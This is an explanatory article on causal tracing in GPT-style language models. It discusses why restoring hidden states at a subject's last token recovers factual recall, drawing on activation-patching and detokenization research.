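# Why causal tracing concentrates factual recall effects on the last subject token

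## How causal tracing works and what it finds at the subject's tokens

In causal tracing, a researcher gives a language model a prompt about some subject, scrambles the part that names the subject, and then restores single pieces of the model's internal state to their original values, one at a time, to see which of them bring back the right answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* to find out where GPT-style models recall facts. They found strong effects in two places. One is at the very end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other is at the last token of the subject's name, about a third of the way through the network. This second effect needs more explanation because, at that token, the model does not yet have access to the words that follow,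 including those that specify which fact about the subject the prompt asks for.

Each fact in these experiments consists of a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", "The Space Needle" is the subject, "is in downtown" expresses the relation, and "Seattle" is the object. The prompt ends right before the object. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the experimenter can track how the probability of "Seattle" changes.

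### Tokens, layers and left-to-right attention

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the conference slides for the same work under its later title, Meng, Bau and colleagues split the example prompt into seven tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "downtown". The subject's last token is "le", the end of "Needle", which on its own has nothing to do with towers or Seattle. If the model's internal state at "le" strongly affects the answer, it must be because of what the model has brought to that position from the tokens before it.

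The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. In GPT-2, the embedding also encodes the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces an updated vector for every token, called a hidden state. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model behind the main results, has 48 layers, so the seven tokens in the example produce 336 hidden states. Causal tracing maps these states on a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other.

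Each layer changes a hidden state by adding two things to it. For the token at position i and layer l, the update is

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + attention output(i, l) + MLP output(i, l)

The attention layer moves information between positions. For each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens it may read, takes a weighted mixture of what it finds there, and adds the result to that token's hidden state. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it a feed-forward network) never looks at other positions. It takes one token's vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to come back to the original length:

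MLP(z) = W₂ σ(W₁ z)

Here W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices and σ is the nonlinear function. In GPT-2 the attention layer runs first, and the MLP layer takes the sum of the previous hidden state and the attention output as its input. Both layers also normalise their inputs, which the formulas leave out. Many researchers think of the MLP layer as a memory in which the first matrix detects a pattern in the vector and the second writes out what the model has learned to associate with that pattern. If a GPT-style model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the MLP layers are a natural place to look for it.

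Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so any hidden state is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the attention and MLP layers have added at that position so far. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing the internals of language models, describes this running sum, commonly called the residual stream, as a shared memory that each block reads from and writes to. Most of this description of GPT-2 also applies to current models. The survey lists two differences of detail: newer models usually add position information inside the attention layers instead of at the embedding, and many use an MLP with an extra gating matrix.

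In GPT-style models, a mask in the attention layers lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, "Need" can draw on "The" and "Space" but not on "le". The hidden state at "Space" is therefore the same in every layer whether the text continues with "Needle" or "Shuttle". The hidden state at "le" is the first that can reflect the full name.

GPT-2 XL computes the probabilities for the next token from a single vector, the hidden state of the last prompt token after the final layer. Here that token is "downtown", so attention has to carry any information the model computes about the Space Needle at the name's tokens to "downtown" before it can affect the prediction.

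### The clean, corrupted and restored runs

Causal tracing compares three passes through the model. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the experimenter stores all the hidden states and the probability of "Seattle".

The corrupted run uses the same prompt, but the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of all four subject tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") before the first layer. The embeddings of "is", "in" and "downtown" are unchanged, but their hidden states soon become corrupted too, because these tokens come after the subject and attend to it. The probability of "Seattle" drops, though not necessarily to zero, because "is in downtown" still implies a city and the model can make a reasonable guess without information about the subject.

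The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings. The experimenter picks one cell of the grid, such as "le" after layer 15, and replaces its corrupted hidden state with the one from the clean run. The model then runs without further intervention. In the next layer, attention at "le" again reads from "The", "Space" and "Need", which are still noisy, so noise can re-enter the restored vector. If the probability of "Seattle" rises anyway, the clean vector must have held information that the rest of the network could use. The experimenter repeats this for every other cell.

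Two differences summarise the outcome. The total effect is the damage done by the noise:

total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

The indirect effect is the part of the damage that one restoration undoes:

indirect effect of state (i, l) = P(Seattle, state (i, l) restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Causal tracing takes its vocabulary from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Judea Pearl distinguished direct from indirect effects in 2001, and Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to gender bias in language models in 2020. In causal tracing, the cause is the subject's name, the outcome is the answer, and each hidden state serves in turn as the intermediate variable.

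The indirect effects of the 336 states do not add up to the total effect. The hidden states at "le" after layers 14 and 15 hold much the same information, so restoring either may recover much the same share of the total effect, and a sum would count that share twice. Restoring the state at the last prompt token after the final layer always recovers the total effect, because the model's answer is computed from that vector. This is why the strong region at the end of the prompt, the late site, attracted less attention than the early site at the end of the name.

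A subject can also be corrupted by substituting a different name instead of adding noise. Meng and colleagues took a prompt about Shaquille O'Neal's sport, which GPT-2 XL correctly answers with basketball, and copied in one hidden vector at a time from a matching prompt about Megan Rapinoe, who plays soccer. At some positions, a single vector changed the answer to soccer. The positions with strong effects again formed an early site at the last token of the name and a late site at the end of the prompt.

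### The measurements in GPT-2 XL

A map for one prompt can be misleading, so the main result is an average over 1,000 facts. Meng and colleagues drew them from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that they built for testing edits to a model's knowledge. Tracing only makes sense for facts that the model gets right, because otherwise there is no correct prediction to disrupt. To find such facts, they gave GPT-2 XL a sentence opening from the dataset, let it continue with its most probable token at each step, and kept the cases in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. The prompt for the experiment is all the text up to that object, including any words the model generated on the way, so it can end in a word like "downtown" instead of the template's "in".

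Over these 1,000 prompts, the correct object gets an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run. An average this low is consistent with the model having learned the facts, because the most probable next token often has a probability well under one half when several continuations make sense.

The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. Each prompt is run with ten different draws of noise, and the results are averaged so that one unusual draw does not determine them. An earlier version of the paper used a fixed noise level of 0.1 for GPT-2 XL, but embeddings vary in size between models, and the level had to be lowered to 0.03 for GPT-NeoX and 0.025 for GPT-J, both open models from EleutherAI. Measuring the noise in standard deviations puts models on a common scale. The choice of three standard deviations makes the noise deliberately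 strong. The paper also tested noise that matches the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and noise spread evenly between minus three and plus three standard deviations. Both disrupted the answer less, but still enough for a trace.

Prompts and names differ in length, so "position 4" has no common meaning across 1,000 facts. To average the results, Meng and colleagues sort the positions into six groups. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", these are the first subject token ("The"), the middle subject tokens ("Space" and "Need"), the last subject token ("le"), the first token after the subject ("is"), the further tokens ("in"), and the last prompt token ("downtown"). The grouping fits the question well, but it puts quite different tokens in the same group. For example, the last subject token is a meaningless fragment in "The Space Needle" but a complete surname in many names of people.

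Corrupting the subject lowers the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, an average total effect that the final version of the paper gives as 18.6 percentage points. In the early site, restoring a single hidden state recovers the most at layer 15 of the last subject token, where the average indirect effect is 8.7 points. The paper counts layers from zero, so layer 15 is the sixteenth of 48. Restoring this one vector out of several hundred thus recovers nearly half of the lost probability, while all the other subject positions remain corrupted. Meng and colleagues attribute most of this early effect to MLP layers. Restoring the first or middle subject tokens does less on average, although for some facts one of those tokens matters more. Meng and colleagues also plotted the averages with 95% confidence intervals, and the differences between the peaks and their surroundings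 are too large to be due to chance in the sampling of the 1,000 facts.

One figure in the appendix does not match the main text. In the appendix, restoring the last subject token around layer 15 raises the average score from 8.47% to 15.0%, a gain of about 6.5 points, while the main text gives a gain of 8.7. The total effects nearly agree, at 18.5 points in the appendix (27.0 minus 8.47) and 18.6 in the main text. The paper does not explain the difference in the gains. The same 8.47% and 15.0% appear in the earlier version, which used a fixed noise level of 0.1, so they may be old numbers that were not updated when the noise changed. The 15.0% could also be a copying error, because the same appendix gives 15.0% as the result of restoring MLP outputs over a run of ten layers. The better figure to use is 8.7, because it appears in the main text of the final version alongside the total effect.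 Using it instead of 6.5 raises the effect from about a third of the total to nearly half but does not change its location.

The appendix gives yet another figure for the same token, 19.5%, because it averages in a different order. The 19.5% takes each fact's score at the layer where restoring the last subject token helped that fact most, then averages those best scores. The 15.0% averages over all facts at each layer first, then takes the best layer. The order matters when facts peak at different layers. If one fact reaches 30% at layer 10 and 10% at layer 20, and another does the reverse, the average of the best scores is 30%, but the average at either layer is 20%. The average of the maxima can never be lower than the maximum of the averages.

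The 19.5% figure therefore better estimates how much a single well-chosen state can do for a given fact. It represents a recovery of about 11 points, or roughly 60% of the total effect. It is a little too high, because the best of 48 noisy measurements will sometimes be high by chance. The fixed-layer average is too low for this purpose, because it combines facts whose peaks lie a few layers apart. It would look modest even if every fact had a sharp peak somewhere. Both averages are in percentage points, which gives more weight to facts that the model completes with confidence. A fact with a clean probability of 5% can lose at most five points, even if the noise reduces that probability to zero.

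GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, so these numbers are best read as a historical starting point. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also repeats the trace on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters and 44 layers. It uses the same prompts, except those for which the larger model would have given a different answer. In both models the early site again appeared at the last subject token. The pattern is therefore not unique to one network, but all three models share the left-to-right rule, so we can't tell from these results what happens without it.

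### Three claims behind one phrase

A common summary of this result, that factual recall happens at the last subject token, combines separate claims about the method, the architecture and what the model has learned. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

When the whole name is corrupted, restoring one hidden state at the last subject token brings back more of the answer, on average, than restoring one at an earlier subject token. The GPT-2 XL figures establish this directly. They measure how far a single clean vector can repair a corrupted run, but they don't show what the model was doing at that position in the clean run. The state at "le" might matter because the model has just retrieved "Seattle" there. It might equally matter because it identifies the subject as the Space Needle, and some later step needs that information. Either way, restoring it would raise the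 probability of "Seattle".

Under left-to-right attention, the last subject token is the first position whose hidden state can depend on the entire name. This follows from the attention mask, so it is true of every GPT-style model, even one with random weights. But the mask does not determine what the model computes at that position. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the last subject token is "le", and the hidden states at "is", "in" and "downtown" can also depend on the whole name.

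Meng and colleagues hypothesize that the MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject while the model processes the last subject token. In their account, each of these layers takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs remembered properties of it. These properties accumulate in the hidden state, and attention in the higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. Since "le" comes before "is in downtown", the model would have to retrieve the Space Needle's city, perhaps together with other facts about the tower, before any word in the prompt had indicated that a location was needed.

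Training could have produced a different network under the same mask, one that assembles the name at "le", passes it to "downtown", and looks up the city only there. Causal tracing could still show a strong effect at "le" in such a network, because restoring that one state would supply the name for the later lookup.

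## How restoring one state under left-to-right attention favours the last subject token

Causal tracing restores one hidden state and leaves the noise in the rest of the subject. How much this recovers depends on what the clean vector contains and how much noise the later layers mix back in. Regardless of training, the attention mask partly determines this and puts the earlier tokens of a name at a disadvantage.

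### What a clean vector repairs at each position

Suppose the experimenter restores the embedding of "The" in the corrupted run of "The Space Needle is in downtown". No token comes before it, so attention at this position brings in no noise. Each layer then computes a clean hidden state from the clean state below it, so restoring the embedding also restores all 48 hidden states at that position. The same would be true if words came before the subject, because their embeddings have no added noise and they cannot attend to later tokens.

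Restoring "The" at a higher layer repairs less. If we insert the clean vector after layer 20, the states at that position are clean only from there on. Later tokens have already attended to the noisy states in all the layers below, and the restoration doesn't reverse the effects of that.

Restoring the state at "The", "Space" or "Need" never supplies the rest of the name, however early the restoration comes, because a state cannot depend on the tokens after it.

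The opposite is true at "le". Its embedding holds only a word fragment, and if the experimenter restores it, attention in the first layer mixes in noise from "The", "Space" and "Need". But early layers combine the tokens of a name at its last token, so a clean vector restored after those layers carries information about all four tokens. Although attention then mixes in noise from the other three, later layers only add to the clean vector, so they can still use the information it holds.

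In GPT-2 XL, restoring a state at the subject's last token has a larger average effect than restoring one at its first token, even though it exactly repairs only one vector and restoring the first token repairs 49. The content of the restored vector must therefore matter more than the number of states it repairs.

Noise from elsewhere can still reduce how much a restoration recovers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives an example from a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Zhang and Nanda restored a small group of attention heads that steer the choice between the two names. This recovered the model's whole preference for the right name (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) when the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence with one name swapped,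 but only 0.49 when the corruption was Gaussian noise. They speculate that noise was still reaching the later heads by other routes.

### The expected curve over layers

These arguments give a rough curve for each position in the prompt, with some exact points. A hidden state after the final layer affects the answer only at the last prompt token, because no later layer remains to carry information there from other positions. A token after the subject already has a clean embedding, so restoring that embedding changes nothing.

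| Restored position | At the embedding | In the layers between | After the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subject | exactly 0 | exactly 0 | exactly 0 |
| First subject token | usually its highest point | falls as other tokens finish reading it | exactly 0 |
| Middle subject tokens | one piece of the name | can rise as earlier pieces arrive, then falls | exactly 0 |
| Last subject token | one piece of the name | rises as the name comes together, then falls | exactly 0 |
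| Between the subject and the last prompt token | exactly 0 | rises only if the model gathers useful information there | exactly 0 |
| Last prompt token | exactly 0 | rises as information about the subject arrives | the total effect |

This table assumes that each name has several tokens. If a name has only one, restoring its embedding removes all the noise, so the curve starts at the total effect and can only go down.

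The effect of restoring the last subject token's state should rise across the layers where the model combines the name and fall once attention has finished carrying that information to later tokens. The peak at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL is consistent with this. Meng and colleagues also restored attention outputs at the last prompt token in runs of ten layers, and the run centred on layer 32 had the largest average effect, which fits the same account. If much of the information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt around that layer, restoring the clean vector at "le" in layer 40 is too late to help much.

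The table's entries that are not exact are only expectations, because a transformer is not linear and can handle a mix of clean and noisy vectors badly. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, restoring hidden states before the last subject token lowered the probability of the right answer on average. Restoring the last subject token had a large positive effect even in early layers, where the table predicts that only one piece of the name is recovered, though a single piece can be very informative when it is a surname.

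Only tokens before the end of the name have this disadvantage. The mask would let the model assemble the name at "is" just as well as at "le", so the strong early effects at "le" reflect something the model has learned.

### An invented example

Small numbers make the argument easier to check. The following network is invented, and none of its values come from a real model.

A name has two tokens, and a third token ends the prompt. With noise on both name tokens, the right answer scores 0.1. The network has three layers:

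- In layer 1, attention at the last name token reads the first name token, so that the last one holds the whole name.
- In layer 2, an MLP layer at the last name token looks up the fact. This works only if both parts of the name are clean, and it adds 0.6 to the score.
- In layer 3, attention at the end of the prompt collects the result. It also reads the first name token directly, and if that token is clean, this adds 0.1.

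The clean run therefore scores 0.8, and the total effect is 0.7. The middle column below gives the result of restoring a clean state in the corrupted run, as causal tracing does. The right-hand column gives the result of the reverse experiment, which replaces a clean state with a noisy one in the clean run.

| State | Gain from restoring it | Loss from corrupting it |
|---|---|---|
| First name token, embedding | 0.1 | 0.7 |
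| First name token, after layer 1 or 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Last name token, embedding | 0 | 0.6 |
| Last name token, after layer 1 or 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Either name token, after layer 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both embeddings together | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The lookup depends equally on the first and last parts of the name. Yet the best restoration at the first token gains 0.1, while the best one at the last token gains 0.6, because the two parts are combined at the last token. Restoring the embeddings separately gains 0.1 and 0, but restoring them together gains 0.7, because the lookup works only when both are restored.

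Corrupting a single embedding ranks the tokens in the opposite order. Noise on the first token causes a drop of 0.7, because it disrupts both the lookup and the direct contribution, while noise on the last token causes a drop of 0.6. Someone who saw only this column might conclude that the first token matters more.

Moving the lookup to the end of the prompt would not change the 0.6 for the last name token after layer 1, since the lookup would still need the combined name. But if the model combined the two name tokens only at the end of the prompt, restoring the last name token at any layer would gain nothing, because the other name token would still be noisy. If GPT-2 XL handled most names this way, Meng and colleagues would not have found a strong early site at the last subject token.

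### Sufficient states and necessary states

Restoring and corrupting a state give different results because they test different properties. Restoring a state in a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting a state in a clean run ("noising") tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), who use these terms in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither result implies the other.

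Their toy circuit resembles the case of a subject's name. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the combination to raise the model's score for "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output recovers the answer, but restoring the head's output or either embedding alone has no effect. Corrupting any one of these four in the clean run breaks the answer. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps. In the same way, a clean vector at "le" from layer 15 contains the results of all the earlier computation at that position, including any information attention had copied from "The", "Space" and "Need".

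Two variations on the invented network show how much the tests' results can differ. The 0.6 now depends on two lookups in neighbouring MLP layers at the last name token, and the experimenter restores or corrupts the output of one lookup at a time.

If the answer needs both lookups, restoring either output alone gains nothing, because the other is still wrong. Restoring both gains 0.6, and corrupting either one in the clean run loses the full 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an AND gate, which switches on only when both of its inputs are on. A trace that restores one output at a time would miss both lookups, even though the model needs both.

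If the two lookups are redundant, either is enough by itself, like the inputs of an OR gate. Restoring one output gains 0.6, and restoring the second as well gains nothing more. Corrupting one in the clean run has no effect because the other is still enough, so in this case the corruption test misses both.

Hidden states are less prone to this problem than the outputs of individual layers. The hidden state after both lookups is a running sum that includes both outputs, so restoring it gains 0.6 in either variation. Meng and colleagues found this difference in GPT-2 XL, where restoring one hidden state could recover much of the answer, but restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect. They took this as a sign that the decisive information accumulates over several layers. A strict AND gate would also produce negligible effects, as would a long series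 of contributions that are each too small to measure.

Automated circuit searches have the same asymmetry. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores components one at a time and discards any whose restoration leaves the output unchanged. At an AND gate, restoring the first input doesn't change the output, so the search discards that input from the circuit but leaves it clean. Restoring the second input does change the output, because both inputs are now clean, so the search keeps the second. The search order alone determines which input ends up in the circuit.

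Redundancy also occurs in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads, which do little in a normal run but take over when an experimenter disables the head that usually performs the task. In one study they cite, the backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss, so disabling the original head still had an effect, though one much smaller than the head's normal contribution.

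Corrupting a single state is also an imperfect test of necessity. If the experimenter replaces the clean run's state at "le" after layer 15 with a noisy vector, the tokens "The", "Space" and "Need" are still clean, and attention in layer 16 can read them. The model may then partly rebuild the name, just as noise partly returns after a restoration. In that case, a small loss would show only that the model can recover from the damage.

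*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction between sufficiency and necessity in terms of causal inference. If changing a set of components changes a model's behaviour, those components are one way to control it, but other sets may work equally well. Claiming that a component was necessary for a particular answer means claiming what would have happened without it, which depends on what else is held fixed. The paper recommends testing in both directions as a practical step towards closing the gap.

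The central result in GPT-2 XL shows only that restoring one state is enough to partly recover the correct prediction. It gives no reason to think that the model can do without the earlier tokens, because everything the state at "le" contains about "Space" had to come from the "Space" token.

### Noise on one token beyond the subject

In the standard experiment, the last subject token is also the last token with noise added to its embedding. A sceptic might therefore argue that the peak occurs there because the noise ends there, and that it has nothing to do with names.

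Meng and colleagues tested this by also adding noise to the token after the subject. In the example prompt, the noise would then run from "The" to "is". If the peak followed the edge of the noise, it should have moved to "is", but it stayed at the last subject token, both in their individual examples and in the averages. The MLP layers there still had pronounced effects, though somewhat smaller ones. Meng and colleagues attribute the decrease to damage to the relation, since noise on "is" makes the model less able to work out what the prompt says about the subject.

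This is good evidence against the simple version of the edge explanation, but the test moves the edge by only one token, often a short word like "is" that carries little information about the relation. The test also does not change the disadvantage of the earlier name tokens, because "le" is still the first position that can hold the whole name.

An experimenter could examine that disadvantage by adding noise to one name token at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest this for their toy circuit, with one set of prompts that replaces only "Nobel" and another that replaces only "Peace". In the invented network, noise on the first name token alone lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1. Restoring that token's embedding then raises the score by the full 0.7, while restoring the last token after layer 1 raises it by 0.6. The model and the two restorations are unchanged, but restoring the first token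 now has the larger effect.

### Tracing the relation instead of the subject

One can also corrupt the words that express the relation instead of the subject. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of tokens to corrupt can change the result a great deal on the task with John and Mary. GPT-2 small has three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. Their traces missed most of these heads when they corrupted the second mention of John, but nearly every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the first mention of John together with Mary. A trace picks out the parts of a model that handle the difference between the clean and the corrupted prompt, so a trace that corrupts only the subject can easily miss what the model does with the relation.

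Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, ran such a trace on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, adding Gaussian noise to the relation and restoring the outputs of MLP and attention layers. Averaged over all layers, the effect was 2.23 percentage points at the last relation token and at most 0.06 at any other position. The pattern was similar in GPT-J (3.15 points against at most 0.06) and much fainter in Llama-2 (0.06 against at most 0.02). They conclude that the model works out the relation mainly at the relation's last token.

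Here, as in the subject result, the effect appears at the end of the phrase. But the last relation token in these prompts is also the last prompt token, as the paper notes. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the final "of" ends the relation and is also where the model computes its answer. All information about the relation has to reach that token eventually, whether or not the end of a relation phrase has a special role. The subject trace does not have this problem, because in "The Space Needle is in downtown" three tokens separate the end of the name from the answer.

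Some of the contrast with other positions follows from the set-up. In the top layer, an MLP output at any position except the last cannot affect the answer, so averaging over layers favours the last prompt token. In the prompt about Marco Reus, the subject comes before all the noise, so its hidden states are clean in both runs and restoring anything there has exactly zero effect. The low values at the subject tokens are therefore not evidence that the subject matters less.

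The set-up does not dictate the range of layers. Liu and colleagues found that the MLP layers at the last relation token contribute from the early layers through to the middle-late ones, which suggests that the model builds up its answer gradually there. As further support, they converted the hidden state at that token in each layer into a ranking of the whole vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were possible objects for the relation, such as countries for citizenship. In GPT-2 XL this count rose until about layer 36 and then levelled off, and blocking the MLP layers reduced it much more than blocking attention. This is reasonable evidence that candidates of the right kind accumulate at the end of the prompt, but it still doesn't show whether they accumulate there because the relation ends or because the prompt does.

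Some of the prompts offer a partial check. In "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", most of the relation comes before the subject and ends well before the answer. If restoration favoured the end of any noisy phrase, the "of" before the name should show a clear effect. Liu and colleagues report an average effect of only 0.03 points for the words before the subject. But this average covers all those words, so the effect at the last one could be stronger, and the noise on the final "is" would weaken the effect of restoration at any earlier word.

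By contrast, *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023), which used 1,207 facts and GPT-2 XL, and *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (2024) also trace relations but report strong effects in the early layers at the corrupted relation tokens. Both find that attention layers play a role as well as MLP layers, and take this as evidence about where the model stores relational knowledge. The averages in "Relation Also Knows" may hide such an effect, because one of one percentage point in three of the 48 layers would average about 0.06 points across all 48.

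However, a strong effect in early layers is weak evidence about where a fact is stored. Restoring a noisy word near the embedding just removes part of the noise. If "born" is the only word that distinguishes a relation from others, a clean "born" will bring back much of the answer wherever the model stores its knowledge of birthplaces. "Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?" itself concludes that causal tracing from a single perspective cannot determine where a fact is stored, because tracing the relation points to different parts of the model than tracing the subject does.

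A better test would use prompts in which the decisive relation word comes before the end. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a suitable pair, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of", as an illustration, but report no measurements. The prompts differ only in the relation word, and both end in "of". Tracing many such pairs could show whether the model does important computation at the relation word, separately from the last prompt token.

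## How early layers combine a name at its last token

The attention mask lets the hidden state at "le" depend on all four tokens of "The Space Needle", but in a network with random weights that state would be an arbitrary mixture of them. In the early layers of a trained model, attention copies information from the earlier name tokens to the last one, and MLP layers combine it with the last token's own vector. Further MLP computation in these layers adds what the model has learned about the subject, such as its city. Researchers call combining the tokens "detokenization" and adding the attributes "subject enrichment".

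When a model reads "Space Needle", it can't recall Seattle at "Space", because the text might still be about the film *Space Jam* or a space station. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* to explain why facts about a subject collect at the end of its name. If the model added Seattle to the state at "Space", the addition would be wrong in most texts, and later tokens could not correct it. Some names are recognisable before their last token. For instance, the tokens "The", "E" and "iff" may be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.

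This explains why the model doesn't retrieve the city before "le", but not why it retrieves it there rather than later, at "is". A plausible reason is that language models learn to predict the next token at every position. At "le", the information that the text is about a tower in Seattle already helps with that prediction.

### Recognising whole words

Some of the most direct evidence on detokenization comes from ordinary words that tokenizers split into pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether real words can be told apart from nonwords by a model's hidden states. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words while keeping each token in its usual place, so an ending like "ing" still came at the end. They then took the last token's hidden state in Llama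 2 7B, a 32-layer model, and tried to classify it as word or nonword from the groups its four nearest neighbours belonged to.

A classifier that used the hidden state at the last token to distinguish words from nonwords did little better than chance in the first few layers, but was right 89% of the time by layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, accuracy reached only 61%, although that token also comes from a familiar sequence. The attention mask treats words and nonwords identically, so the difference in their hidden states must come from training. The classifier only shows that the hidden state contains this information, and the model might not use it.

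Kaplan and colleagues also split words that normally have a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at "ts" with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. For about 40% of words with a typo, the hidden state even matched the correctly spelled word.

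Most names have no embedding of their own to compare with, but the method in *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need one. The experimenter takes a hidden state from one run and inserts it into a run on a different prompt, which is written to make the model put the state's content into words. To study names, the prompt can list several subjects with a short description of each and end with a placeholder for the inserted state. The model then continues with a description of whatever the state represents. These descriptions can become more specific from one layer to the next, which a classifier with a fixed set of answers can't capture. The paper places this gradual identification of an entity in the early layers. It also treats results from earlier methods as indirect evidence that information about the subject builds up at its last token after a few layers.

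Kaplan and colleagues used the same method with a prompt to repeat a word, replacing the word with the last token's hidden state. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 wrote out all the tokens of the original word in 64% of cases. This is better evidence than the classifier, because the model itself can use the vector as a word, even though it never received such vectors as input during training. But it doesn't show that the model relied on the vector in the original text. For 22.6% of the words, no layer gave the right result, so either the model doesn't combine every word at its last token or the method misses some.

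### An attention step and an MLP step

To combine "Michael" and "Jackson" at "Jackson", attention has to read from the right earlier token. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for this ability in the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model, without running it on any text. The input to GPT-2's first layer at position i is the sum of a token embedding eᵢ and a position embedding pᵢ. Leaving out normalisation, the score that decides how much one attention head at position i reads from position j is

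score(i, j) = (eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ

where W is a matrix and b a vector, both computed from the head's learned weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms, which separate the influence of the tokens from that of their positions.

The term eᵢ W eⱼᵀ measures how strongly one token tends to attend to another, regardless of their positions. For "Jackson" in head 7, the highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary of 50,257 were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". More generally, Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's scores picked out tokens that often come directly before the current one in real text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88. The terms that depend only on position give higher scores to nearby tokens, and when Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on real text, head 7 attended mostly to the nearest tokens.

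So even the first layer has learned to read from nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word or name. The analysis covers only that layer of a 12-layer model, and it doesn't show what later layers do with the information or how the model avoids combining neighbouring tokens that are separate words. Kaplan and colleagues did observe that attention differs between split words and single-token words when a model processes text. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a split word attends more to the tokens before it than a single-token word does, and in later layers it attends less.

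Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the contributions of attention and MLP layers by intervening in the model. They took 8,933 words for which Llama 2 7B has a single token and split each into two pieces. If the model has recombined the pieces, its hidden state at the second piece should resemble its hidden state for the intact word. They measured this similarity in layer 30, near the end of the network, and found that it predicted the model's behaviour quite well. For the fifth of words with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

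Where a word is split can affect whether the model combines its pieces correctly. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model continued almost as it would after the intact word. But after "advance" and "d", it predicted endings such as "raft" and "iet", apparently treating "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

In the main experiment, they paired words that shared a piece, one of which the model reassembled well and the other badly. They copied the output of a single attention or MLP layer at the second piece from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far this moved the final state towards the successful word. For instance, copying the attention output from "po" + "or" into "err" + "or" should make the final state look more like "poor".

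| Pieces in common | Example | Gap closed by attention in layer 1 | Largest gap closed by one MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second piece | "po" + "or", "err" + "or" | 53% | 28% (layer 2) |
| First piece | "fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od" | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |

When two runs differ only in the first piece of a split word, the model needs information from another position, and attention supplies most of it. When only the second piece differs, attention brings in nearly the same information in both runs, so copying its output from one run to the other changes almost nothing. The result then depends on how the MLP layer combines that information with the token already there. Copying the attention output closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% on the same measure for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", so attention contributes much more when the tokens form a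 single word.

Kaplan and colleagues think of the MLP step as looking up a word in an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter disagree, because the result changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP layer's output up or down, with no threshold at which the word suddenly appeared. This doesn't rule out a lookup, because they scaled the output after the MLP layer had computed it, and scaling down a vector that came from a lookup could also weaken its effect gradually.

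Longer words take more layers to combine. The model closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Some information from the first piece reaches the last through the pieces in between. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle pieces of five-piece words at layer 2, similarity at the last piece fell by 21%, compared with 9% for three-piece words.

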